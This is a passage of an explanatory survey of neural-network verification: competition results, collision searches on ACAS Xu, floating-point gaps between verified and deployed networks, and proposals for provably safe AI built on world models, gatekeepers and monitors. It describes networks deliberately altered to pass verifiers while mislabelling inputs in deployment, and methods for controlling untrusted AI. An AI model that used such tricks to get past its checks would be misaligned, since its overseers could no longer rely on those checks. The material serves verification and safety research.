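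1. Try some inputs, in case one of them violates the property.
2. Calculate bounds on the output. If they prove the property, stop.
3. Otherwise split the problem into two parts and repeat these steps on each.

A verifier can split an input's range into smaller ranges or split a ReLU into its two cases. Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, where halving the ranges of all five inputs gives only 32 regions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving all their ranges would give 2³⁰⁷² regions, so verifiers usually split on ReLUs for image networks. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the problem is linear and a linear solver can solve it. Branch and bound can therefore be complete, but in the worst case it must check exponentially many combinations of ReLU states.

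### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool gets credit for proving the property or finding a *counterexample*, an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of questions in the main part of the competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 sets in the main part, with 3,373 questions in all.

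The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 questions (about 94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and left about 200 unresolved.

ACAS Xu is now easy by these standards. The organisers asked 186 questions about its networks and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools answered all of them, finding that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. All three ran on machines with graphics processors, so some of the improvement since 2017 comes from hardware.

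Results for the winning tool on other networks were more mixed:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| Image classifiers with a short time limit | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84% |
| Classifiers for 100 types of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
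| Generating pictures of a car at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 95% |

The *parameters* are the weights and constants set during training. Their number is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The picture generators are among the largest networks in the competition, but they have only five inputs, which probably makes them easier to verify.

Most of the questions about image classifiers concern *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an image *x* if it gives *x* the same label as every image *x′* whose values each differ from those of *x* by at most a small amount ε. If ε is 2/255, for example, each colour value can change by up to two of its 255 steps. A proof covers every combination of these changes, but only for that one image, so it does not show that the network would recognise the same object from another angle.

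The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on which questions people submitted. Almost a third of them, 1,080, came from a single set about networks with only 4,000 parameters, while the designers of several sets made them harder by removing questions that a basic method could already answer. A broader test covered six image classifiers trained with the aim of making them provably robust. Their developer gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them, and α,β-CROWN failed to finish on 5% of the questions overall and 14% of those about one network. Networks trained to be robust to larger changes were also less accurate. One type classified 84% of ordinary test images correctly when ε was 2/255, but only 57% when ε was 8/255.

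The verifiers are part of the trusted computing base, and some gave wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The right answer to most questions isn't known beforehand, so a false claim of proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some sets of questions therefore have known answers. One consists of networks built from 3-SAT problems, using a construction like the one in the NP-completeness proof, and another contains counterexamples placed where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce proofs for its claims.

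The second-place tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, so AI has reduced the work needed to build a verifier.

### How far this is from a language model

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The competition included only 18 questions about it, and in some of them only one pixel could change. The *transformer*, the design behind current language models, appeared mainly in very small versions. Two transformer image classifiers had between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and only two or three layers. Their designers had simplified them to make verification feasible, and the classifiers labelled about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

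Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 10 million times as many as either of the small transformers. Verification time depends on how many cases the verifier has to split, so it would not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of parameters. But nobody in the competition proved anything about a network close to that size.

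One set of questions did involve language, and it shows how people get around the problem. The task is to recognise certain kinds of sentence, such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a machine. A pretrained language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs then classifies the list. The designers reworded each sentence in different ways, converted the rewordings to lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them all. The verifier has to prove that the small network gives the right label everywhere in the box.

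This proof does not cover the language model. If a user words the question in a way the designers did not try, the language model might produce numbers outside the box of inputs that the proof covers. The verifier checks the small network because that is feasible, but the larger language model does much of the work of interpreting the question.

### Collisions after the networks had passed

The ACAS Xu properties describe *open-loop* behaviour, meaning what a network outputs for one set of inputs. Whether two aircraft collide depends on *closed-loop* behaviour, in which the drone follows the advice, both aircraft move, the inputs change, and a network gives new advice a second later. A proof that the drone always turns when an intruder is directly ahead does not show that it turns soon enough or that later advice will not undo the turn. Katz and colleagues recognised this and suggested combining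 their method with one that analyses the aircraft's motion.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the complete system prevents collisions. They combined the 45 networks with a simple model of flight and made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The drone also keeps a constant speed and changes only its heading.
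- The sensors are perfect.
- The drone follows all advice immediately and exactly, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, just outside the system's range. A collision here means a *near mid-air collision*, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

The number of possible encounters is infinite, so Bak and Tran simplified the problem by rounding. The networks receive positions, speeds and headings rounded to a grid, for example to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. For each point on the grid, a computer can simply run the network and record the advice. The search then works backwards from the collisions:

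1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups. With the grid above there are 1,267,200.
2. For a group of collisions and a given piece of advice, calculate exactly where the aircraft would have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier positions at which the networks would really have given that advice.
4. Repeat from those positions. If the search runs out of earlier positions, no encounter leads to that group. If it gets back to a point outside the system's range, it has found a collision course.

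The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The collisions could have been artefacts of the model's rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and unrounded inputs. The aircraft collided in the replays too.

In one encounter, a slow drone began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but could not get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix this. In a more worrying encounter, the system created the danger by directing the drone, which was already moving away from the intruder's path, to turn back into it.

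The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so the angle jumps from one end of the range to the other when the intruder passes directly behind the drone. In a third encounter, the advice changed at that moment from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and the aircraft collided a few seconds later. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

Simulation alone would have missed some of these cases. Earlier researchers had simulated 1.5 million encounters with the networks, including sensor errors, and estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000. Those results could not show whether the networks or the sensors caused the near collisions. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under their own ideal assumptions. Each batch contained about 17 collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same height,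 but there were only about seven in all 150 million encounters when the difference in height was changing. In the same-height simulations, the drone's highest speed in any collision was 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882.

Bak and Tran also obtained a proof of safety, but only for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million groups of collisions. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision under the original networks.

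The collisions are stronger evidence against the system because they occur under favourable assumptions. A system that fails with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder does not meet its basic purpose. The same assumptions weaken the proof of safety, which does not cover an intruder that turns or a drone that reacts late. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could pass through the 500-foot danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say they could extend the method to cover the time between checks.

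Rounding also limits the proof, which covers only the system with rounded inputs. Without rounding, the networks might give different advice near the edge of a grid cell. Bak and Tran suggest building the rounding into the aircraft's software, although this would make the advice slightly worse. The networks would then receive only inputs that the verifier had checked, and the system would again behave like a large table.

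## Neural networks verified in exact arithmetic and run in floating point

Bak and Tran's safety proof for ACAS Xu covered only rounded inputs. Rounding also happens at almost every step of the arithmetic inside a network, and most verifiers ignore that rounding. They analyze the *theoretical network*, which is the formula evaluated with real numbers of unlimited precision. Users get answers from the *deployed network*, in which particular hardware and software evaluate the same formula with limited precision. The binary search proof was simplified in a similar way, by treating 32-bit integers as unbounded.

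### Why the order of addition matters

A *floating-point number* is a whole number multiplied by a power of two, and the whole number can have only so many digits. The 64-bit format, called *double precision*, allows 53 binary digits, so it can represent 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 but not 2⁵³ + 1. By default, a computer rounds that last sum to 2⁵³. The order of the steps therefore changes the answer:

- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the 1 disappears in the first step.
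- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, because the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1.

The result of a calculation can also depend on the precision used. In double precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1, but in *single precision*, the 32-bit format that most machine-learning software uses by default, it gives 0.

Rounding can break a property by accident. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. It computes *x* / (|*x*| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as *x* increases. In single precision, *x* = 15 gives 0.9375, but *x* = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The second denominator should be 16.00000286, but the nearest available numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381 and the quotient is too small.

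A unit in a network may add up hundreds of products. A single processor core can add them from left to right, but a graphics processor usually splits them among many threads and then combines the partial sums. The grouping depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. If the threads add their results to a shared total as they finish, the order can change between two runs on the same machine. *TAO* (2025), which describes a protocol for checking that someone else ran a network correctly, also lists merging several operations into one as a cause of such differences.

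Verifiers in the annual verification competition read networks from ONNX files, which list a network's parameters and operations but do not necessarily fix the order of the arithmetic. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, in a single sentence with no mathematical definition. The difference between the network that people verify and the one they run is now called the *implementation gap*, a term that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, credit to Cordeiro and colleagues.

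### Two verification problems

Szász and colleagues argue that verifying the theoretical network and verifying the deployed network are separate problems. Take an image *x*\* and the set *D* of all images within a distance ε of it. Let *f*(*x*) be the score of the right label minus the score of some other label, in exact arithmetic. Proving local robustness in theory means proving, for every other label, that

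*f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x* in *D*.

The deployed network may have several possible outputs for the same image, because the order of addition can vary. Let *r*(*x*) be the set of all values that the environment can produce for that score difference. Proving robustness in deployment means proving that

*z* ≥ 0 for every *z* in *r*(*x*) and every *x* in *D* that the computer can represent.

A verifier is *theoretically sound* if everything it proves is true of the theoretical network, and *practically sound* if everything it proves is true of the deployed one.

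Many verifiers use floating-point arithmetic but are designed to be theoretically sound. Those that use interval bounds, for example, round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove two propositions about what such intervals cover. They consider only sums of fixed numbers, since every network computes sums and any problem with them affects every network.

By Proposition 6.1, the interval always contains the exact sum, whatever order the verifier uses. If the verifier uses the order that gives the smallest deployed result, its lower bound is no greater than any deployed result. If it uses the order that gives the largest, its upper bound is no less than any deployed result. The proof works because the interval contains the floating-point result for the verifier's own order. At each addition, the lower bounds add up to no more than the actual values do, and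 rounding down preserves this. So if the deployed network always adds in one known order, a verifier can follow that order and be practically sound.

Proposition 6.2 says that this guarantee fails if the environment may use any order. The proof is an example with the numbers 1, 1 and 2⁵³:

- The verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2⁵³. Every step is exact, so its interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2.
- The deployed network computes (2⁵³ + 1) + 1. Each 1 disappears in rounding, and the result is 2⁵³.

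The verifier has made no arithmetic error and its interval contains the correct sum, but the deployed value is outside that interval. The linear bounds used in the strongest verifiers do not help, because they reduce to interval bounds for a sum of fixed numbers. Other methods add a safety margin for rounding at each step, but Szász and colleagues show that the rounding error from summing nine 1s and 2⁵³ can exceed that margin.

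A verifier could try to find the order that gives the smallest result, but even ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 different ways, counting every way to group them into pairs. Simple rules for picking an order also fail. Adding the largest numbers first does not always give the smallest result, even though small numbers then tend to disappear. For 2⁵³, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, that order gives 2⁵³ + 6, while adding the small numbers first gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. Kao and Wang showed in 2000 that a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard when the list has both positive and negative numbers.

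The conjecture concerns the exact extremes. A verifier could skip the search and use a bound wide enough for every order, but it would then fail to prove some true properties.

### A digit classifier that depends on its environment

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues made five altered versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each version works normally in some environments and gives wrong labels in others. For two of them, the behaviour depends on the precision of the arithmetic. One labels 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision, and the other does the reverse.

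The outputs of the remaining three versions depend on the order of addition. The researchers ran them in eight environments, each combining one of two software libraries, an ordinary or graphics processor, and either one or ten images at a time. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, one version scored 0.11% when given images one at a time and 98.11% when given ten at a time.

They then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on the first 100 test images. A set-up counted as catching a version if it never reported the network as robust.

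| Altered network | Where it gave wrong labels | Set-ups that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | In the precision chosen by the researchers | 0 of 10 |
| Order, version 1 | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order, version 2 | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order, version 3 | None of the 8 | 0 of 10 |

The first of the three order versions gives wrong labels in exact arithmetic too, so any theoretically sound verifier should reject it. The other two behave normally in exact arithmetic, so a proof that they are robust can be true of the theoretical network even when the deployed network mislabels nearly everything. Szász and colleagues attribute the four catches of version 2 to luck, since those verifiers may have used wider intervals or added the numbers in a different order.

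Nobody saw version 3 misbehave, because very few orders trigger the misbehavior. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still reject version 3, since it is hard to list every order a complex environment might use. That seems right for a verifier that claims to cover any environment. If an engineer could show that a particular machine never uses the harmful orders, a proof of robustness might be correct for that machine.

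None of the verifiers received a description of the environment in which the network would run, and their input formats have no place for one. The experiment's results therefore reflect the problem people give the verifiers more than the quality of individual tools.

### Earlier attacks on verifiers

Researchers already knew that rounding could make a verifier's results false. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two image classifiers to be robust to small changes in an image and did not alter them afterwards. They darkened each test image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, only just certified the network as robust on it, then searched for a nearby image that the real software labelled differently. They tried 32 images from each of two collections on five implementations of convolution, and the search succeeded in 82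 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did not certify any of the darkened MNIST images. Its looser bounds left a margin for error that MIPVerify's exact answers lacked. This protection was accidental, and Jia and Rinard built another network that CROWN was wrong about.

According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues took a different approach in 2021, building a network that exploited numerical errors in the verifier's own optimisation software. When Szász and colleagues tried that network on their ten set-ups, five caught it, three missed it, and two gave no result. More careful arithmetic inside the verifier fixes this kind of fault.

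A verifier with perfect arithmetic would not fix the problem that Szász and colleagues found in 2025, because it would describe the theoretical network exactly but not the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers. Jia and Rinard's method finds particular images at the edge of what a verifier will certify, whereas the altered networks of Szász and colleagues mislabel almost every image when the environment changes.

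### Ordinary rounding is much less harmful

Someone who downloads a network from a stranger has reason to worry that it was deliberately altered. A company that trained its own network mainly needs to know how often ordinary rounding invalidates a proof.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both cases with a certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which has its own correctness proof and computes with exact fractions. For each image, let the margin *m* be the winning label's score minus another label's score. A *Lipschitz constant* *L* limits how fast this margin can change as the image changes. If the certifier finds for every other label that

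*m* > *L*·ε,

then no image within distance ε can get a different label, at least in exact arithmetic. The constant overestimates how sensitive the network is, so one might hope that the spare room would absorb rounding errors.

On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found pairs of images that refuted the certifier's results, but only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the 0.3 usually used for the MNIST network. A search through standard 8-bit images found no failures at the usual values. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny and the certifier usually leaves a margin.

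Murray then altered the networks' weights to make rounding errors much larger, by a factor of about a million for MNIST. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The same search now refuted 24 of those results. It refuted 204 for a network that classifies pictures of clothing and 370 (7.9% of those certified) for one that classifies small colour photographs.

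Manino and colleagues found a few ordinary differences when they converted networks from the verification competition into C programs. Verifiers had produced counterexamples to 208 of the properties, but for two of those properties, none of the counterexamples violated the property when run in C. In those two cases, the deployed version did better than the theoretical one on the inputs tried.

So exact-arithmetic proofs are probably a good guide to how ordinary networks behave in single precision. But a verifier that considers only the theoretical network cannot tell an ordinary network from one that someone has modified to inflate its rounding errors.

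### Fixing the order, or the numbers

Proposition 6.1 implies that engineers can close the gap by making the deployed network add in a fixed order and having the verifier use the same order, precision and rounding. *TAO* mentions libraries that provide reproducible operations for this purpose, and FPRev, a tool that works out the order a given system uses, but it warns that removing the variation has a "non-trivial performance and engineering cost". Graphics processors are fast partly because they can combine results in any order. The proof would also apply to only one combination of hardware and software, so a new library version could invalidate it.

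Verifying the program code directly would take account of such details. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight verifiers for ordinary C programs on 912 tasks, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Given 15 minutes of processor time per task, the tools on average answered 11% of tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly. They did best on single layers, answering 42% correctly. They solved at most 3% of the tasks that used networks from the verification competition.

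CBMC, the bounded model checker that Amazon uses, gave the most correct answers, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, got 162 right and none wrong. Progress in later versions has been uneven. The 2025 version got 231 right but ten wrong, and the 2026 version made no errors but got only 114 right.

*Fixed-point arithmetic* is another way to avoid the problem of order. It represents each number as an integer with an agreed scale, for example 1.25 as 125 hundredths. Integer sums are the same in any order unless they overflow. Multiplication still needs rounding to get back to the agreed scale, but the size of each error has a fixed limit. Szász and colleagues consider this a promising route to practical soundness. Jia and Rinard suggested something similar, with numbers coarse enough that rounding the output removes all differences between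 implementations. The drawback is that engineers have to deploy a different, coarser network, and when Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers knew much less about how to train and verify such networks.

### Bounds that include rounding error

Murray's own certifier keeps ordinary floating-point networks and allows for their rounding errors. It cannot simply use a larger Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. It instead bounds the rounding error separately. Let *m̂* be the margin that the deployed network computes and *m* the exact one. For any image *x′* within ε of *x*, the argument has three steps:

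1. *m̂*(*x′*) is at least *m*(*x′*) − *E*′, where *E*′ limits the effect of rounding on the margin anywhere within ε of *x*.
2. *m*(*x′*) is at least *m*(*x*) − *L*·ε, because *L* is a Lipschitz constant of the exact network.
3. *m*(*x*) is at least *m̂*(*x*) − *E*, where *E* limits the effect of rounding at *x* itself.

The label therefore cannot change if, for every other label,

*m̂*(*x*) − *L*·ε − *E* − *E*′ > 0.

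The certifier also has to show that no number in the calculation becomes too large for the format.

To calculate *E* and *E*′, Murray starts from a standard limit on the error in a sum of *n* products. Let *u* be the largest relative error from rounding one number, which is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. Leaving aside extremely small numbers, the error in the sum is at most

((1 + *u*)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values).

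This wide bound holds whatever order the computer adds in, so there is no need to search for the worst order. For 1, 1 and 2⁵³ it allows an error of about 3, which covers the actual error of 2 in the example for Proposition 6.2. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, but the machine-checked version assumes addition from left to right. The extension to other orders relies on a textbook result.

The certifier accepts fewer examples with the wider bound. Murray recovers some of them by also running the network in double precision before deployment and measuring the actual sizes of the values and rounding errors. The table gives the share of test examples certified for networks run in single precision.

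| Test data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics data (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The method loses little on MNIST but a lot on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the changes the certifier has to allow for, so rounding takes up more of the margin. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because a network with the same design as the CIFAR-10 one lost only 1.16 percentage points when used to recognise handwritten characters. Each example takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a calculation for each network that takes a few seconds to about three minutes.

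The certifier rejected every false result that Murray had found with the earlier certifier. On the altered networks, it certified nothing at the usual values of ε. This is safe, but it leaves users unable to tell which of those networks' answers are reliable.

Murray tested only fully connected ReLU networks. The certifying program is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, and the theory does not yet cover merged operations or hardware-specific code.

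Low precision is another obstacle. Processors designed for neural networks often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and the certifier accepted no examples on any network at 16 bits. ERAN, the other public verifier that accounts for rounding in networks of this size, also verified none at 16 bits. Some of these processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits, which reduces the error, and Murray suggests modelling this next.

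## Proposals to guarantee AI safety with a formal model of the world

Murray's certifier can prove that small changes to an image will not change the label a network gives it, but the proof does not cover what happens after someone acts on the label. People who worry about powerful AI mostly worry about outcomes, such as a drone hitting someone or an AI-designed virus starting an epidemic. A proof about outcomes requires a formal model of the AI's surroundings, and since 2023 several researchers have proposed making AI safe by building such models.

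### Hardware that runs only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that powerful hardware should run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a safety specification. They built on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. The supplier of a program has to find the proof, which may be very hard, but the machine that runs the program only has to check it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker written in 300 lines of Python. Since the check doesn't depend on who wrote the program, the supplier could even be an untrusted AI.

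They divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets it.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

AI would do most of this, but people would control the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. Tegmark and Omohundro think language models are too messy inside to verify easily, so the finished program would generally be ordinary code rather than a neural network. Developers would use a network to learn a task, then have AI extract what the network had learned and rewrite it as code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they attribute the power of neural networks to how the networks learn rather than how they run.

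The plan also covers physical machines. It aims to stop terrorists from making and spreading a virus by allowing DNA synthesisers, AI chips, chip factories and drones to work only after secure hardware has checked a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee control of a superintelligent AI. They rely partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has finitely many states, they reason, a safety property that cannot be proved can be violated, and a powerful AI may find a way to do so.

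This is right for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, although the proof might be too long for anyone to find. It does not follow for a machine in the physical world, because the lack of a proof shows only that a violation occurs in some situation consistent with the axioms, and that situation may never arise. A proof also rules out violations only where the axioms hold, as seL4's timing channels show.

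### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a broader family of approaches with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces evidence, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

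Let *W* be the set of worlds that the model allows. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the AI meets the specification in every world in *W*. A weaker one is a proof that the probability of a violation is at most some small number. Neither proof applies if the actual world is not in *W*. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow more possibilities than can really occur.

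The verifier can check each of the AI's outputs instead of the AI itself. For example, an AI might propose a schedule for a power grid, and the operators would use it only if the verifier could show that the grid would stay stable. Nobody would need to understand how the AI came up with the schedule. A system that lets only verified outputs through is called a *gatekeeper*.

The examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* need very different world models:

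| Task | What the verifier would prove | What the world model has to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program from C to Rust | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws | The permitted inputs and the abilities of an attacker |
| Driving a car | The car follows a ranked set of rules in specified scenarios, and a smaller set elsewhere | The car, the road, the weather, and other people's behaviour |
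| Screening orders for DNA | The risk of harmful use stays below a limit | How the structure of molecules relates to disease |

The first task is close to the refinement proofs for seL4. The last one requires a formal account of a large part of biology.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret comes near the bottom. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics rank higher still. A single system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

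### Weights, worlds and machines

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers on its use for AI claim too much.

He first objected that nobody can reason formally about a model's weights. Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than any network in the 2026 verification competition. He added that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers would make the conclusions "completely irrelevant". That seems too strong, since Murray found that ordinary rounding rarely matters at the usual settings, but the warning is fair for sabotaged networks.

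Neither proposal requires verifying a large language model directly, which the size of the weights rules out. A gatekeeper checks outputs, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace the network with code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this code would be competitive, because he does not expect handwritten or generated code to beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro were counting on rapid progress in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how trained networks work inside, which they called "a very small field". They also acknowledged that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already be as capable as the systems they want to control. As an alternative, they propose having a second AI analyse the first.

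Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. Other critics add that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for deriving what an AI's action will do to a human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues think the laws of physics are the smaller difficulty. They argue that current physics is accurate for everything that matters to today's AI systems, because its known gaps concern conditions in which those systems never operate. But they acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity depends on what human cells are like, which people have to learn by observation. For biology, this concession largely supports the critics, since a proof requires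 such facts whether or not the laws are known.

To the more general complaint that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers.

One is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, the AI should meet the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The formula is sound, but it requires a value for ε, and an estimate from past errors may be far too low when an AI does something new or an attacker is looking for the model's mistakes.

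Some proponents also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so a dangerous AI would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing because a planner needs to find only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every way things can go wrong. The AI's own model might also be impossible for people to read.

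Their last answer is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but it does not show that the assumptions are true, so it justifies using the method more than it justifies calling the resulting safety "guaranteed".

A proof about the design of a DNA synthesiser also does not show that a particular machine still matches that design, since someone may have swapped a chip. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's secret keys, and they want proofs that these sensors would detect every physically possible attack. Such a proof would need its own model of the attacks, and that model might also fail to match reality.

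### Screening DNA and giving advice

Supporters of formal methods usually reply to these objections with more modest proposals: asking narrower questions, designing systems so that people can verify them, making models deliberately pessimistic, and treating proof as one layer of protection among several. How much these proposals help depends on the task.

Hatfield-Dodds said that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a narrower goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Suppose the synthesiser must reject any order that contains 50 consecutive letters from the genome of a listed pathogen. This property is about text, so a proof could cover every possible order without using any biology.

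People use biology to choose the list of pathogens and the 50-letter threshold. The theorem would still be true if a customer ordered 49-letter pieces and joined them, or ordered a pathogen that is not on the list. The proof is possible because the question is narrow enough to exclude these cases, which someone else must then handle.

An engineer can also design this screening program to be easier to verify. It can be a short loop, without a neural network, on a separate chip that controls the synthesiser. To be more cautious, the engineer can make the program reject shorter stretches and near matches, though it will then turn away some harmless orders. The laboratory can still check who its customers are, so it does not have to rely on the proof alone to stop every attack.

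Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that must never give harmful advice to show how difficult a specification can be. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next. Requiring only that the assistant never give advice it *believes* to be harmful would avoid this dependence, but verification would then require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

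A narrower property, such as whether the answer contains a forbidden phrase, is easy to verify, but checking it misses most harmful advice. Designing the system to be easier to verify does not help much either, since nobody knows how to write a simple program that gives general advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a pessimistic approach, which models people by a set of possible behaviours and proves safety for every one of them. If the set includes everything a person might do, almost no advice passes, because somebody could misuse nearly any fact. If the set is smaller, somebody has to justify what it leaves out by some means other than a proof.

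Adding layers of software around the assistant is more useful. Engineers could prove that this software never lets the assistant open a network connection or read another user's files. The proofs would hold whatever the assistant does inside its container, as long as their assumptions about the hardware are correct. But they would not stop the assistant from persuading someone to do something dangerous.

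Even bounded tasks can have poor specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. In the same passage, they report that the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000" for 15 years. A lock with such an easily guessed code could still satisfy a specification that requires only valid credentials.

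The two proposals also differ in how much they rely on proof. Tegmark and Omohundro present proof as the only path to controllable AI, while Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a mixture of methods and say that partial successes, such as verified sensors and remote off-switches, would still be worth having. Hatfield-Dodds also wants formal verification in such a mixture, so his disagreement with Dalrymple and colleagues is mostly about open-ended tasks.

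### Braking on a wet road

A runtime monitor is one of those extra layers. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring an AI system for signs that its world model is inaccurate and switching to a backup if any appear.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary obstacle. Its designers assume that braking always reduces its speed by at least 5 metres per second every second, written 5 m/s². A car with speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *b* stops after

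*v*² / (2*b*) metres.

The controller brakes fully as soon as the gap *d* to the obstacle falls to *v*² / 10, which for this car is 400 / 10 = 40 metres. This rule ignores any delay.

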